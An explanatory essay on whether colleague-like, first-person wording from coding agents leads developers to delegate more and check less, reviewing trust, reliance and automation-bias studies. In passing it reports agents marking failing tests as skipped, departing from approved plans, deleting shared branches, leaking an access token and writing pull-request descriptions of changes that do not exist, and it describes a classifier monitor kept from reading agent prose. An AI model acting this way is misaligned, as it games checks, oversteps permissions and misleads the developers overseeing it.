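# How conversational framing of coding agents shapes how much users delegate

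## What coding agents do and how users hand work to them

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits the files of a software project, runs commands and tests, and reports back to the person who set the task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unlike inline coding assistants, which suggest code for the file a programmer has open, an agent takes an instruction such as "fix the login bug" and may carry out dozens of steps across the project before it reports back. Its messages often read like a co-worker's. The agent uses "I", may apologise, and may have a name or a personality. To find out whether that style leads people to hand over more work and check less of it, one has to know at which points they can check the work.

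### One bug fix, from request to merged code

In a hypothetical case, an online shop subtracts a discount twice when a customer reloads the checkout page. A developer starts a coding agent in the project's folder and types, "Fix the double discount at checkout." The instruction doesn't specify which file to change or how to tell whether the fix works. Vendors encourage this brevity. Anthropic's user guide *How Claude Code works* recommends delegating as if to "a capable colleague" and letting the agent choose the files and commands. The user's first decision is how much to specify. A developer who names the file, the expected result and a test to pass keeps more control than one who types only those six words.

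The agent then gathers context, acts and verifies the result in a loop. To fix the discount bug, it searches the project for checkout code, reads what it finds, runs the existing tests, edits a file and runs the tests again. The user can stop it at any moment with a key press, or type a correction that takes effect before the next step.

Users can ask for a plan before the agent edits anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes out the changes it proposes, and in most sessions it can't edit the source files until the user approves. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the user's choices: approve the plan and let the agent run, approve it but review each edit, or send it back. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. For example, a careful reader might notice that the plan changes the page that displays a price when the bug is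 in the code that computes it.

An agent may not follow a plan the user has approved. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for failures in delegated work. In 763 of the 6,623 failures they identified, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had already approved. People post about what annoyed them, so these counts don't measure how often agents fail, but they are still a reason to keep checking an agent's work after approving its plan.

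A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, these prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Their most important use is to prevent damage that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from inside the company: an agent deleted branches of code on a shared server after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another attempted to alter the structure of a live database. Edits inside the project folder carry less risk because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the developer can restore the earlier version. Claude Code doesn't save such copies of databases or deployed websites.

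Users can switch off many of these prompts with auto-approve settings, which let the agent act without asking about each step. Claude Code's accept-edits mode automatically approves file edits and simple file commands but still asks about most other commands, while its bypass mode removes nearly every prompt. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user and blocks those it flags as risky. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced this default for most subscribers in August, and current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. A developer who changes no settings therefore sees few prompts. OpenAI's Codex has similar controls. It separates the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically reach, from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop for permission. The policies range from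 asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking, and users can also send eligible prompts to a reviewer agent.

As first built, Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's own prose. The engineers removed the prose so that a persuasive justification could not sway the verdict. When they tried including it along with the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on a set of real overstepping actions. Human reviewers do read the agent's prose, including its plan, running commentary and final report, so its tone may influence them.

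In the discount example, the agent has changed line 42 of a file and runs the project's tests, which compare the program's behaviour with known right answers. Passing tests are evidence only about what they cover, and sometimes not even about that. In one account that Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, a user asked the agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. The developer can look at which tests ran, run them again, or reload the checkout page to see the price, but accepting the reported result is quicker.

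The agent ends with a summary of what it did. The developer can also open the diff, which shows the old lines and the lines that replaced them. Version-control software computes the diff from the files themselves, so it is accurate even where the summary is wrong. Reading the diff takes more time and skill than reading the summary, and can take far more for a long task.

In a team, a code change usually takes the form of a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the shared version, with a title and description for reviewers. Agents often write the title and description as well as the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used a formula to screen 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) whose descriptions fitted the code poorly. Among bug fixes, the share was 2.1%. They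 also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched cases by hand, and the most common fault, at 45.4%, was describing changes that the code did not contain. In validation, the formula missed almost half of the clear mismatches that human annotators had found, so the true rate is uncertain.

Reviewers merged 115 of the 406 flagged pull requests (28%), compared with 80% of the rest. Many reviewers evidently noticed that something was wrong, though they would reject a pull request with an empty diff whatever its description said. Merging a request whose description didn't match its code wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the code may have been sound and only the description wrong.

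Merging is the last point at which the developer can check the agent's work or accept it unchecked. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, but it lets the agent push changes straight to the project's main branch unless the project's rules forbid it. The way the team has set up its project therefore determines whether a person looks at the discount fix before it joins the shared code.

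### The same fix in two registers

The agent could end its work on the discount bug by reporting "I've fixed the bug" or "Applied patch to line 42". Miller (2026) draws this contrast in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, arguing that the first wording implies that verification has already happened and the second invites it.

An agent that reports "I've fixed the bug" is claiming that the double discount is gone. The wording also presents a speaker who did the work and, by implication, stands behind it, but it leaves out where the change is, what it does and whether any test ran. An agent that reports "Applied patch to line 42" is claiming only that it made a change at that line, which the developer can check in seconds. That report doesn't indicate whether the bug is gone, and it would be true even if the patch made matters worse. Neither report gives a reason for the change,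 which is a problem in review. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of pull requests on GitHub, found that those rejected for poor design often lacked a rationale, and recommended attaching the plan, the key assumptions, the alternatives considered and the known edge cases.

Miller's pair is a good illustration but would make a poor experiment, because the sentences differ in content as well as register. If developers checked more after reading the second, the cause might be the line number or the missing claim of success rather than the missing "I". Miller's full rules for tool-like output also cut its length by about half, which is another difference. A fairer pair would carry the same facts. One version could read "I changed line 42 so that the discount applies once, and I ran the 31 checkout tests, which all passed," and the other "Line 42 changed: discount applies once. Checkout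 tests: 31 run, 31 passed."

### Trust, reliance, delegation and scrutiny

Trust is a user's attitude or expectation that the agent will do the task well. Researchers usually measure it by asking users. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting, approving or running the agent's work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, notes that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a developer may merge code she doesn't trust because her deadline is an hour away.

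Delegation means that the user lets the agent decide or act instead of doing the task themselves or approving each step. Mittal and colleagues describe it as a transfer of authority to carry out a task, along with considerable discretion over the method. Scrutiny is observable checking, such as reading the changed code, running tests, or rejecting or interrupting an action.

Heavy delegation and light scrutiny are different things. A developer can delegate a lot by turning on auto-approve and still read every line of the diff afterwards. Another can keep formal control over each step but check nothing, clicking through forty permission prompts without reading them.

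Trust influences reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had medical doctors make diagnoses with a simulated AI assistant and report their trust in it after every case. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

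*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker link between trust and reliance, in a task closer to coding. The researchers gave 50 students 14 Python problems with advice from a chatbot, and six of the pieces of advice were deliberately wrong. Students who reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards had followed more of the wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.441, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between students. General trust in AI, measured beforehand, did not significantly predict how much wrong advice they followed. The chatbot answered follow-up questions with an OpenAI model from early 2024, but the researchers had scripted the advice itself, so the model's age probably matters little. The timing of the trust questionnaire matters more. Students who had followed bad advice without noticing had good reason to trust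 the chatbot afterwards, so a trust questionnaire cannot replace a count of the errors people accept.

### Why the approval rate is not enough

Overreliance means accepting the agent's work when it is wrong. It is a matter of conduct, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also stresses, and one can count it. Its opposite is underreliance, the rejection of work that was correct:

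Overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Underreliance = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

Pitts and colleagues scored their students this way. Other studies count fewer cases. Srinivasan and Thomason, for instance, include only those in which the person's own first answer differed from the AI's. That works for a diagnosis, but a developer who hands over a bug usually has no first answer to compare. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a review of research on AI in programming tools, defines over-reliance as accepting output without sufficient validation. A developer who merges code without reading it, and is lucky that it is correct, has relied too much by that definition but not by the formula above. Her failure to read the code still matters, and it shows up as low scrutiny.

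In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 100 actions, 5 of which are harmful, and two users each approve 97. User A rejects three harmful actions, while User B rejects three harmless ones.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions approved | 97 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Harmful actions approved | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 0 of 95 | 3 of 95 |
| Overreliance | 40% | 100% |
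| Underreliance | 0% | 3.2% |

The two users have the same approval rate, yet one stopped most of the harm and the other stopped none. The rate alone can't distinguish them because approvals equal 5 × overreliance + 95 × (1 − underreliance), which is one equation with two unknowns. A perfect reviewer would have approved 95 actions, so we can conclude from 97 approvals only that at least two harmful actions got through.

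Companies can easily record approval rates. Anthropic, for example, reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Computing overreliance requires knowing as well which actions were harmful, and in everyday work often nobody does. Asking users afterwards is of limited help, because the 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves, as Anthropic did with one dangerous command in each of 1,053 test sessions.

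The same method could isolate the effect of wording. Two groups of developers would review the same 100 actions, including the same 5 harmful ones, with the same facts in every prompt and report. One group would read them in a colleague's register and the other in a tool's. If the first group stopped fewer of the harmful actions, the wording would have reduced useful checking. A drop only in rejections of the other 95 would mean that it had reduced unnecessary ones. Both groups must see the same actions because checking less is sensible when an agent has become more reliable. Miller measured how far a set of written rules could change an agent's register but did not test its readers, and calls the effect on their behaviour the "most pressing open question".

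## Why human-like wording might reduce checking

The main reason to think that colleague-like wording reduces checking is that it leads users to see the agent as human-like, and therefore as more competent or better-intentioned than a plain program. For example, a developer reads "I've fixed the double discount" and, perhaps without noticing, takes it as coming from a person. People who report a fix in those words usually know the code and mean well, so she expects the fix to be good and closes the report without opening the diff.

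Each step can fail on its own. The developer may read "I" as a product convention and not imagine a person behind it. She may imagine a colleague but assume that colleague is careless. Or she may think highly of the agent and still read the diff, out of habit.

Each step therefore needs its own evidence. To show that wording makes people see a human-like agent, an experimenter has to vary only the wording and record how people treat the speaker. To show that this raises expectations, the experimenter has to ask about ability and intentions separately, because a charming agent could raise expectations of one and lower expectations of the other. To show that people check less, the experimenter has to measure their behaviour. Most of the experiments below cover a single step, and they used quizzes, forecasts and desktop computers, not code.

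### Politeness to a computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford ran experiments on the idea, which they called "computers are social actors", that people apply social rules to machines. Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrated one such rule by saying that you would probably be kinder about their book if one of them phoned to ask how you liked it than if a stranger did.

The best-known experiment, from 1994, applied this rule to a desktop computer. Thirty Stanford undergraduates each read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a 12-question test on it. The computer showed every student the same score, eight correct answers, along with praise for its own teaching. The students then rated the session on adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly". Ten typed their ratings into the same computer, ten used an identical computer in another room, and ten filled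 in a paper form. On the combined index, the score was 5.6 among students who answered on the same computer and 4.5 among those who used the other one.

The computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and the experimenters kept out voices, pictures and any words that suggested a self or emotions. If students were polite even to that machine, social treatment doesn't depend on the first person, and removing "I" from a coding agent's reports might leave much of that treatment in place. The experiment can't show what adding "I" would do, because no group read a version that used it.

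The result also poses a problem for the argument that human-like wording reduces checking. Politeness explains the gap only if the students privately thought less of the computer than they told it. A developer who is polite to a coding agent but privately doubts its work still has good reason to read the diff.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attribute such results to habit. People have practised politeness and reciprocity so often that social cues trigger the behaviour even when they don't believe the machine is a person. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had earlier described this kind of mindlessness, in which people seem to be thinking about what they do but follow an old script and miss details that matter. In their best-known experiment, people at a photocopier let a stranger with a few pages go first almost as readily for an empty reason (the stranger had to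 make copies) as for a real one. When the stranger had many pages, the empty reason no longer helped. If checking works in a similar way, a confident "I've fixed it" should reduce checking most for small changes and least where a mistake would be serious.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) offered a different account in their three-factor theory of anthropomorphism. They treated seeing a human-like agent as an inference that people make more readily when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, when they want to understand or predict something, and when they lack company. On this account, a coding agent's use of "I" and its apologies would bring knowledge about humans to mind. An agent that takes forty unexplained steps would make the user want an explanation, and a programmer who works alone all day might be more inclined to see it as company.

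If habit drives the response, nearly everyone should show it, as Reeves and Nass claimed, whereas the three-factor theory predicts that the effect of the same wording will vary with the user and the situation. Studies that tried to separate unthinking from sincere anthropomorphism had given mixed results, according to the University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies*.

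Wording is probably one of the weaker cues that prompt people to respond socially to technology. Lombard and Xu (2021) reviewed the experiments in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* and sorted cues by strength. They hold that a face, eye gaze, gesture, human-sounding voice or human-like shape can evoke a social response on its own, but that language can't do so reliably. Informal, warm and self-referential language evokes more of a response than cold or formal language. A coding agent in a terminal window has no face or voice, so its language matters more. But Lombard and Xu also argue that responsiveness should be enough by itself to trigger social perception. A coding agent answers questions and does a programmer's job whichever wording it uses, so switching to tool-like wording removes only some of the cues.

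### When researchers repeated the experiment

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 participants, using the original scripts and omitting only the paper form. The politeness effect disappeared, with participants giving the computer 5.7 whether they rated it on the same machine or the one next door. The sample had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and the original difference was about three times that size, judging by its test statistic.

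Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. The numbers fit equally well with another explanation, which is that the 1994 effect may have been much smaller than it looked, or absent. With ten people in a group, only a very large difference can reach statistical significance, so the differences reported in small experiments tend to be larger than the real ones.

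Heyselaar raises the possibility that participants in 2022 may have assumed the two computers shared data and been polite at both, which would reconcile the results with the theory. Both groups rated the computer about as highly as the "polite" group had in 1994. One would expect this if everyone was being polite, but also if the newer participants simply liked the session more.

Other experiments compare machines with people directly and find that people respond less socially to machines. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants made more effort to appease or engage an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. *One size fits all?*, a 2026 study, adapted a test of everyday considerateness to robots and found that participants didn't show robots the consideration people show each other. Neither result rules out some social response to machines, but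 the claim that people treat them "as if they were people" is too strong.

Language models might revive the effect, since they are newer than desktop computers and far better at conversation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* assumes for this reason that the theory applies to them, but this is not one of its findings. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, however, summarises a revision of the theory in which frequent users of such systems may develop habits specific to machines, which replace the ones they use with people. A developer who has worked with a coding agent for a year may have learned to read its "done" as "probably done". If so, experiments on newcomers will overstate how much wording affects her.

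### Seeming competent and seeming well-intentioned

If the developer does take the agent for something like a colleague, her expectations could rise in two ways. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performance trust, the expectation that a system is able and reliable, from moral trust, the expectation that it is ethical and sincere. "I've fixed the bug" seems to bear mainly on performance trust, and an apology mainly on moral trust. A preprint cited in that paper reports that people find it natural to say they trust an AI but not that they trust the moon, so questions about an AI's sincerity at least make sense to them.

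Superficial features can make people rate something more highly. In one of the experiments that Nass and Moon reviewed, people thought that a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people judge polite AI systems to be more trustworthy. Both findings concern people's judgements and don't establish what people then do.

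It is harder to show that a cue works through the user's sense of a human-like presence. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) reports a study designed to test this with an AI presenter of health information. The study compared packages of many and few human-like cues, and measured whether participants felt that someone was present and responsive. Comparing packages can show whether cues matter at all, but it can't isolate the effect of wording, because any difference in trust reflects the whole package.

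*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested how an AI's warmth affects people's decisions. Participants approved or rejected something, talked with an AI that varied in warmth and in how much it was tailored to them, and then decided again. In every condition, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection. Of the types of trust analyzed, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.04). The researchers found no evidence that warmth or tailoring influenced decisions through trust.

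Participants in that experiment could be persuaded but had no work to inspect, so it didn't test checking. Still, its results count against the idea that users accept a friendly agent's work because they like the agent. Perceived competence seems a more likely reason. If so, an assured "I've fixed the bug" from a coding agent would be more worrying than a cheerful greeting.

### What automation does to checking without any charm

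Psychologists studied how people supervise machines in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls it misuse when people rely on automation when they shouldn't, and disuse when they neglect automation that would help. These terms roughly correspond to overreliance and underreliance. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveyed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found that people sometimes underuse AI that would benefit them and sometimes over-rely on deficient systems.

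*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) concludes that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, in which people rely on a machine when it is capable and hold back when it isn't. By this standard, a register that makes users doubt a good agent is as much a failure as one that makes them believe a bad agent. Using the same register in every report can make users more or less suspicious of all the agent's patches, but it doesn't help them tell the good patches from the bad ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

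*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes two ways attention fails when people use automation. In complacency, people who are busy with other tasks monitor a reliable machine too little and miss its failures. In automation bias, they use its output as a substitute for looking at the evidence. They then overlook problems the machine doesn't flag, or follow its advice when other information shows it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in experts and novices.

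Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured the size of this effect in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students in a simulated flight task had to watch gauges, which were always right, and respond to certain events. Some also had a computer aid that usually alerted them to the events. On events that the aid failed to flag, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

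A plain monitoring aid was enough to produce that gap. Developers who skip a friendly coding agent's diffs might therefore skip a terse agent's diffs just as often. The two-register experiment sketched earlier could test whether friendliness makes a difference.

### When checking pays

A small model shows how a change in belief could change checking. It is an illustration, not a description of how developers decide. Reading a change before accepting it pays when

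p × d × L > c

where p is the error rate that the user believes the agent has, d is the chance that reading would reveal an error, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of reading.

Suppose an undetected error takes 200 minutes to fix later, reading the diff takes 3 minutes, and reading catches half of all errors. A developer who believes that 4% of the agent's changes are wrong expects reading to save her 0.04 × 0.5 × 200 = 4 minutes, so she should read the diff. If she believes the rate is 2%, she expects to save only 2 minutes and should skip it. She breaks even at 3%. Because her decision depends on the error rate she believes rather than the true one, wording that lowered her estimate from 4% to 2% would stop her from reading even if the agent made as many mistakes as before.

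Whether this harms her depends on the true error rate. If 4% of changes are wrong, then over 100 changes she saves 300 minutes of reading but loses 400 minutes to the two errors she would have caught, a net loss of 100 minutes. If only 2% are wrong, she saves 100 minutes overall.

The effect of wording also depends on the stakes. If an error would lose the user 2,000 minutes, reading the change is worthwhile whenever they believe the error rate is above 0.3%, so lowering their estimate from 4% to 2% doesn't change whether they should read it. In the model, as in the photocopier experiment, wording should therefore matter most for changes of modest importance.

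Wording could also change the other quantities. A report that gives the file and line number makes checking easier, which lowers c. An agent that seems to take responsibility for its work might make the developer feel that the loss is partly someone else's, which lowers L in her mind. Lombard and Xu cite a 2004 experiment by Hinds and colleagues in which people felt less responsible for a task when they worked with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one.

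Politeness could raise c. If opening the diff feels like questioning a colleague, and the developer would give up one minute to avoid that awkwardness, c rises to 4 minutes and reading the diff is worthwhile only if she believes the error rate is above 4%. The awkwardness may be slight, since the agent doesn't react when she opens a diff. But this effect, like the one through responsibility, could reduce checking without any increase in trust.

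The model does not account for lapses of attention. A developer may be sure that reading diffs is worth the time and still click past the twentieth one of the afternoon without reading it.

### From belief to delegation

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measures the belief represented by p in the model, but as accuracy instead of error. Its 240 participants worked through three tasks with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of 30 trials, participants chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

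When a participant's estimate was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they let the AI answer were about a fifth higher. With beliefs about the AI held constant, participants who felt more confident in their own ability delegated less.

After each success or failure, participants changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy by about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, would require. They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy on grammar is no guide to its accuracy on pictures. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task did not help predict this starting estimate once participants' beliefs were accounted for.

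If wording affects what users expect, and they revise those expectations slowly, the effect would persist for a while after the evidence began to contradict it. A developer who has just had a fluent conversation with an agent about the design of her shop might carry some confidence from it into the shop's database changes. In the checking example, a 2-point shift is enough to change the decision. However, the 3-point carry-over comes from people whose estimates had much more room to move, so it may not apply to a developer who already thinks the agent is right 96% of the time.

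Biswas and colleagues did not vary the AI's wording. Their participants could only let the AI answer or answer themselves, so the experiment shows what makes people hand work over, but not what makes them check it.

### High trust, with verification

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) let participants choose to use an AI's help and verify the output independently, as a middle option between rejecting the help and delegating fully. They recruited 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano, four-fifths of them in computer science and engineering, to answer questions about short videos. In each of 392 trials, a participant inspected an answer presented as an AI's, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and said which of the three options they would choose for a similar task in future.

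| Trust rating | Trials | Reject | Use and verify | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 175 | 88 (50%) | 84 (48%) | 3 (2%) |
| 3 | 153 | 26 (17%) | 109 (71%) | 18 (12%) |
| 4 | 64 | 0 (0%) | 37 (58%) | 27 (42%) |

Participants reported high trust (a rating of 3 or 4) in 217 trials, but in 172 of these (79%) they chose to keep control by verifying or rejecting. Full delegation nevertheless rose with trust, from 2% of trials at the lower ratings to 42% at the top rating. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. At the same level of trust, participants also became slightly more willing to delegate with each successive task.

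The participants were stating intentions, and choosing "use and verify" on a form is easier than verifying. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who received explanations of an AI's suggestions didn't always read them in detail. The 79% is therefore better read as the share of high-trust cases in which people thought they should check. The share in which they would have checked is probably lower.

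### Where trust and reliance come apart

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared how much people said they trusted an AI with how often they agreed with it. The researchers asked participants to imagine working in a university support office and to predict which students would drop out. A simulated AI gave advice on 15 cases and was wrong about four. Among the 298 people who finished, questionnaire trust scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI. The scores accounted for about 6% of the variation between people, compared with about a fifth in Pitts and colleagues' study of programming students, which counted only responses to wrong advice.

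Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, because a person may agree with the AI after having the same idea independently. But the correlation was also 0.25 when reliance was measured more strictly, by how often people gave up their first answer when the AI disagreed. Participants who knew little about the subject reported less trust than the others but relied on the AI just as much.

Some participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, a step that earlier researchers had recommended to make people think for themselves. This raised the odds of accepting the AI's wrong answers by more than half, even though it did not change reported trust overall.

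People can trust an AI system more than they rely on it, or rely on it more than they trust it. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust an AI system but don't use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that students interviewed trusted human experts more but relied more on AI. It attributes their trust to how knowledgeable a source seemed, and their reliance to how easy the source was to approach. If developers are like these students, they could give more work to an agent that talks like a colleague without changing their opinion of its code.

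What people already think also affects how they judge an answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion look less closely at its reasoning. The developer may quickly approve a plan that matches their own hunch about the discount bug, however it is worded.

Skilled people with a reason to care can do fairly well at deciding when to rely on AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 24 matches of a quiz game in which 23 expert players teamed up with AI agents. They recorded 387 decisions about whether to let an agent answer unseen and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer the players had seen. The players failed to use correct suggestions in 3.7% of opportunities and were misled by wrong ones only 1.5% of the time. The agents' stated confidence was little help, and when human and AI disagreed, it was almost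 useless for telling who was right.

If the links from wording to human-likeness, from human-likeness to trust, and from trust to reliance are all weak, the overall effect on reliance is tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that colleague-like wording makes an agent seem 0.3 standard deviations more human-like, and that each standard deviation of human-likeness adds 0.3 standard deviations of trust. Suppose also that each standard deviation of trust adds 0.25 standard deviations of reliance, as the correlation in Spillner and colleagues' study would suggest if it were entirely causal. Wording would then change reliance by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.02 standard deviations, and an experiment would need roughly 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The 0.25 could well be too low, since trust and intended delegation were much more closely correlated within individual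 participants in Chiatti and colleagues' study. If it isn't, a noticeable effect of wording on checking would have to come mainly from something other than trust, such as a feeling of shared responsibility or a reluctance to question a colleague.

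## Chat interfaces and first-person statements

When a coding agent replies "I've fixed the double discount", the user is exchanging messages with it, it refers to itself as "I", and it claims that the discount is now right. A designer can change each of these features separately, although people often treat them as one. For example, the same claim could appear in a chat window as "Double discount fixed", or in a build log with no chat as "I fixed the double discount".

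For the discount bug, pronoun and claim combine like this:

| Claim | With "I" | Without "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Success | I fixed the double discount. | Double discount fixed. |
| An edit | I changed line 42. | Line 42 changed. |
| Doubt | I'm not sure this fixes the double discount. | It's unclear whether this fixes the double discount. |

Either sentence in the bottom row gives a developer a reason to open the diff. Miller's two sentences, "I've fixed the bug" and "Applied patch to line 42", differ in both claim and pronoun, while the two sentences in each row here make the same claim.

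### Chat compared with other interfaces

Much of the research on chat interfaces comes from explainable AI (XAI), which gives users tools for seeing why a model made a prediction. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. For each of ten applications, participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

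One group saw only the prediction. A second could also explore five kinds of explanation in a dashboard, such as which features of the application had counted most towards the prediction. Two more groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat with buttons and menus, and one of these chats directed users to the features they had named as important. The last group typed questions to a chat agent built on GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

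The researchers used questionnaires to measure trust and understanding. They also measured understanding by comparing the features participants thought most important with the ones the model weighted most. They measured reliance by counting how often participants gave up their first answer when the AI disagreed, and how often they kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
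|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Moving the explanations from a dashboard to a scripted chat did not significantly change people's understanding, trust or reliance. According to the paper's abstract, chat improved understanding and trust, but the paper's statistical tests don't support that. Offering interactive explanations at all had a larger effect, roughly halving the share of correct answers that people kept when the AI disagreed.

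The GPT-4 group did worse than the dashboard group: its members kept fewer of their correct answers, and their idea of which features mattered was further from the model's own ranking. He and colleagues suspect that fluent explanations made people feel they understood the AI better than they did. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The result itself also calls for caution because they added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. And since the AI was wrong on only about three of the ten applications, each person's score for keeping correct answers rests on three decisions at most.

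The GPT-4 group also took almost twice as long as the dashboard group. Part of that was probably waiting for the model to reply, but the result is still a reason not to use time as a measure of scrutiny. A developer could spend an hour questioning an agent about its patch and end up more convinced by a wrong answer.

A better chat interface can also help. *SimXAI* (2026) kept the explanation tools of an older system, TalkToModel, and replaced only the conversational component. Participants' accuracy rose from 59.0% to 92.1%, and their average time fell from 7.4 minutes to 5.8. Success in that study seems to have depended on getting information out of the system, whereas the loan participants, like users of coding agents, also had to notice when the AI was wrong.

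In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether users could spot a model's errors. They trained a bike-rental prediction model on too little data so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting higher demand in strong winds. Forty-two participants practised on 16 cases with the model's explanations in view. Some could question a chat assistant built on a language model, and the others had a fixed page of questions and answers. Everyone then made new predictions without help and took a quiz on how the model worked and where it went wrong.

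The chat group identified 34% of the model's weak spots and the other group 31%. They scored 50% and 47% on understanding the model, and their prediction errors were nearly the same. None of these differences was significant. With about 21 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Kruschel and colleagues are therefore too confident when they expect little change from a much larger sample on the grounds that the observed effects were small. Participants also made only modest use of the help they had, so the result is weak evidence about people who talk to an assistant all day.

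In all of these studies the AI advised and the person decided. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that acts. They built a website-management application in which users could create, read, update and delete records by clicking or by telling a chat agent to do it. Seventy-three students worked through 16 tasks. One group had only the ordinary interface, a second also had the agent and could choose between them, and a third had both but was told to rely on the agent as much as possible.

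Some participants with a chat box used the agent for many tasks and others hardly at all, even in the group with those instructions. Differences between people accounted for about half the variation in how many messages participants sent. The number of messages did not differ significantly by type of operation. Participants sent an estimated 0.39 messages per task for deletions, about the same as for reading records and more than the 0.25 for updates, although deletions are the hardest to undo.

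These results are not enough to conclude that people ignore risk when they delegate. The records belonged to an experiment, so a wrong deletion had no consequences for the participants. The application also opened the relevant page after each successful action, so participants could check the result at a glance, and message counts don't show who did. In a test of wording, it would be better to have each developer work with both registers, because if each works with only one, existing differences between developers can easily hide its effect.

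### "I found" and "the system found"

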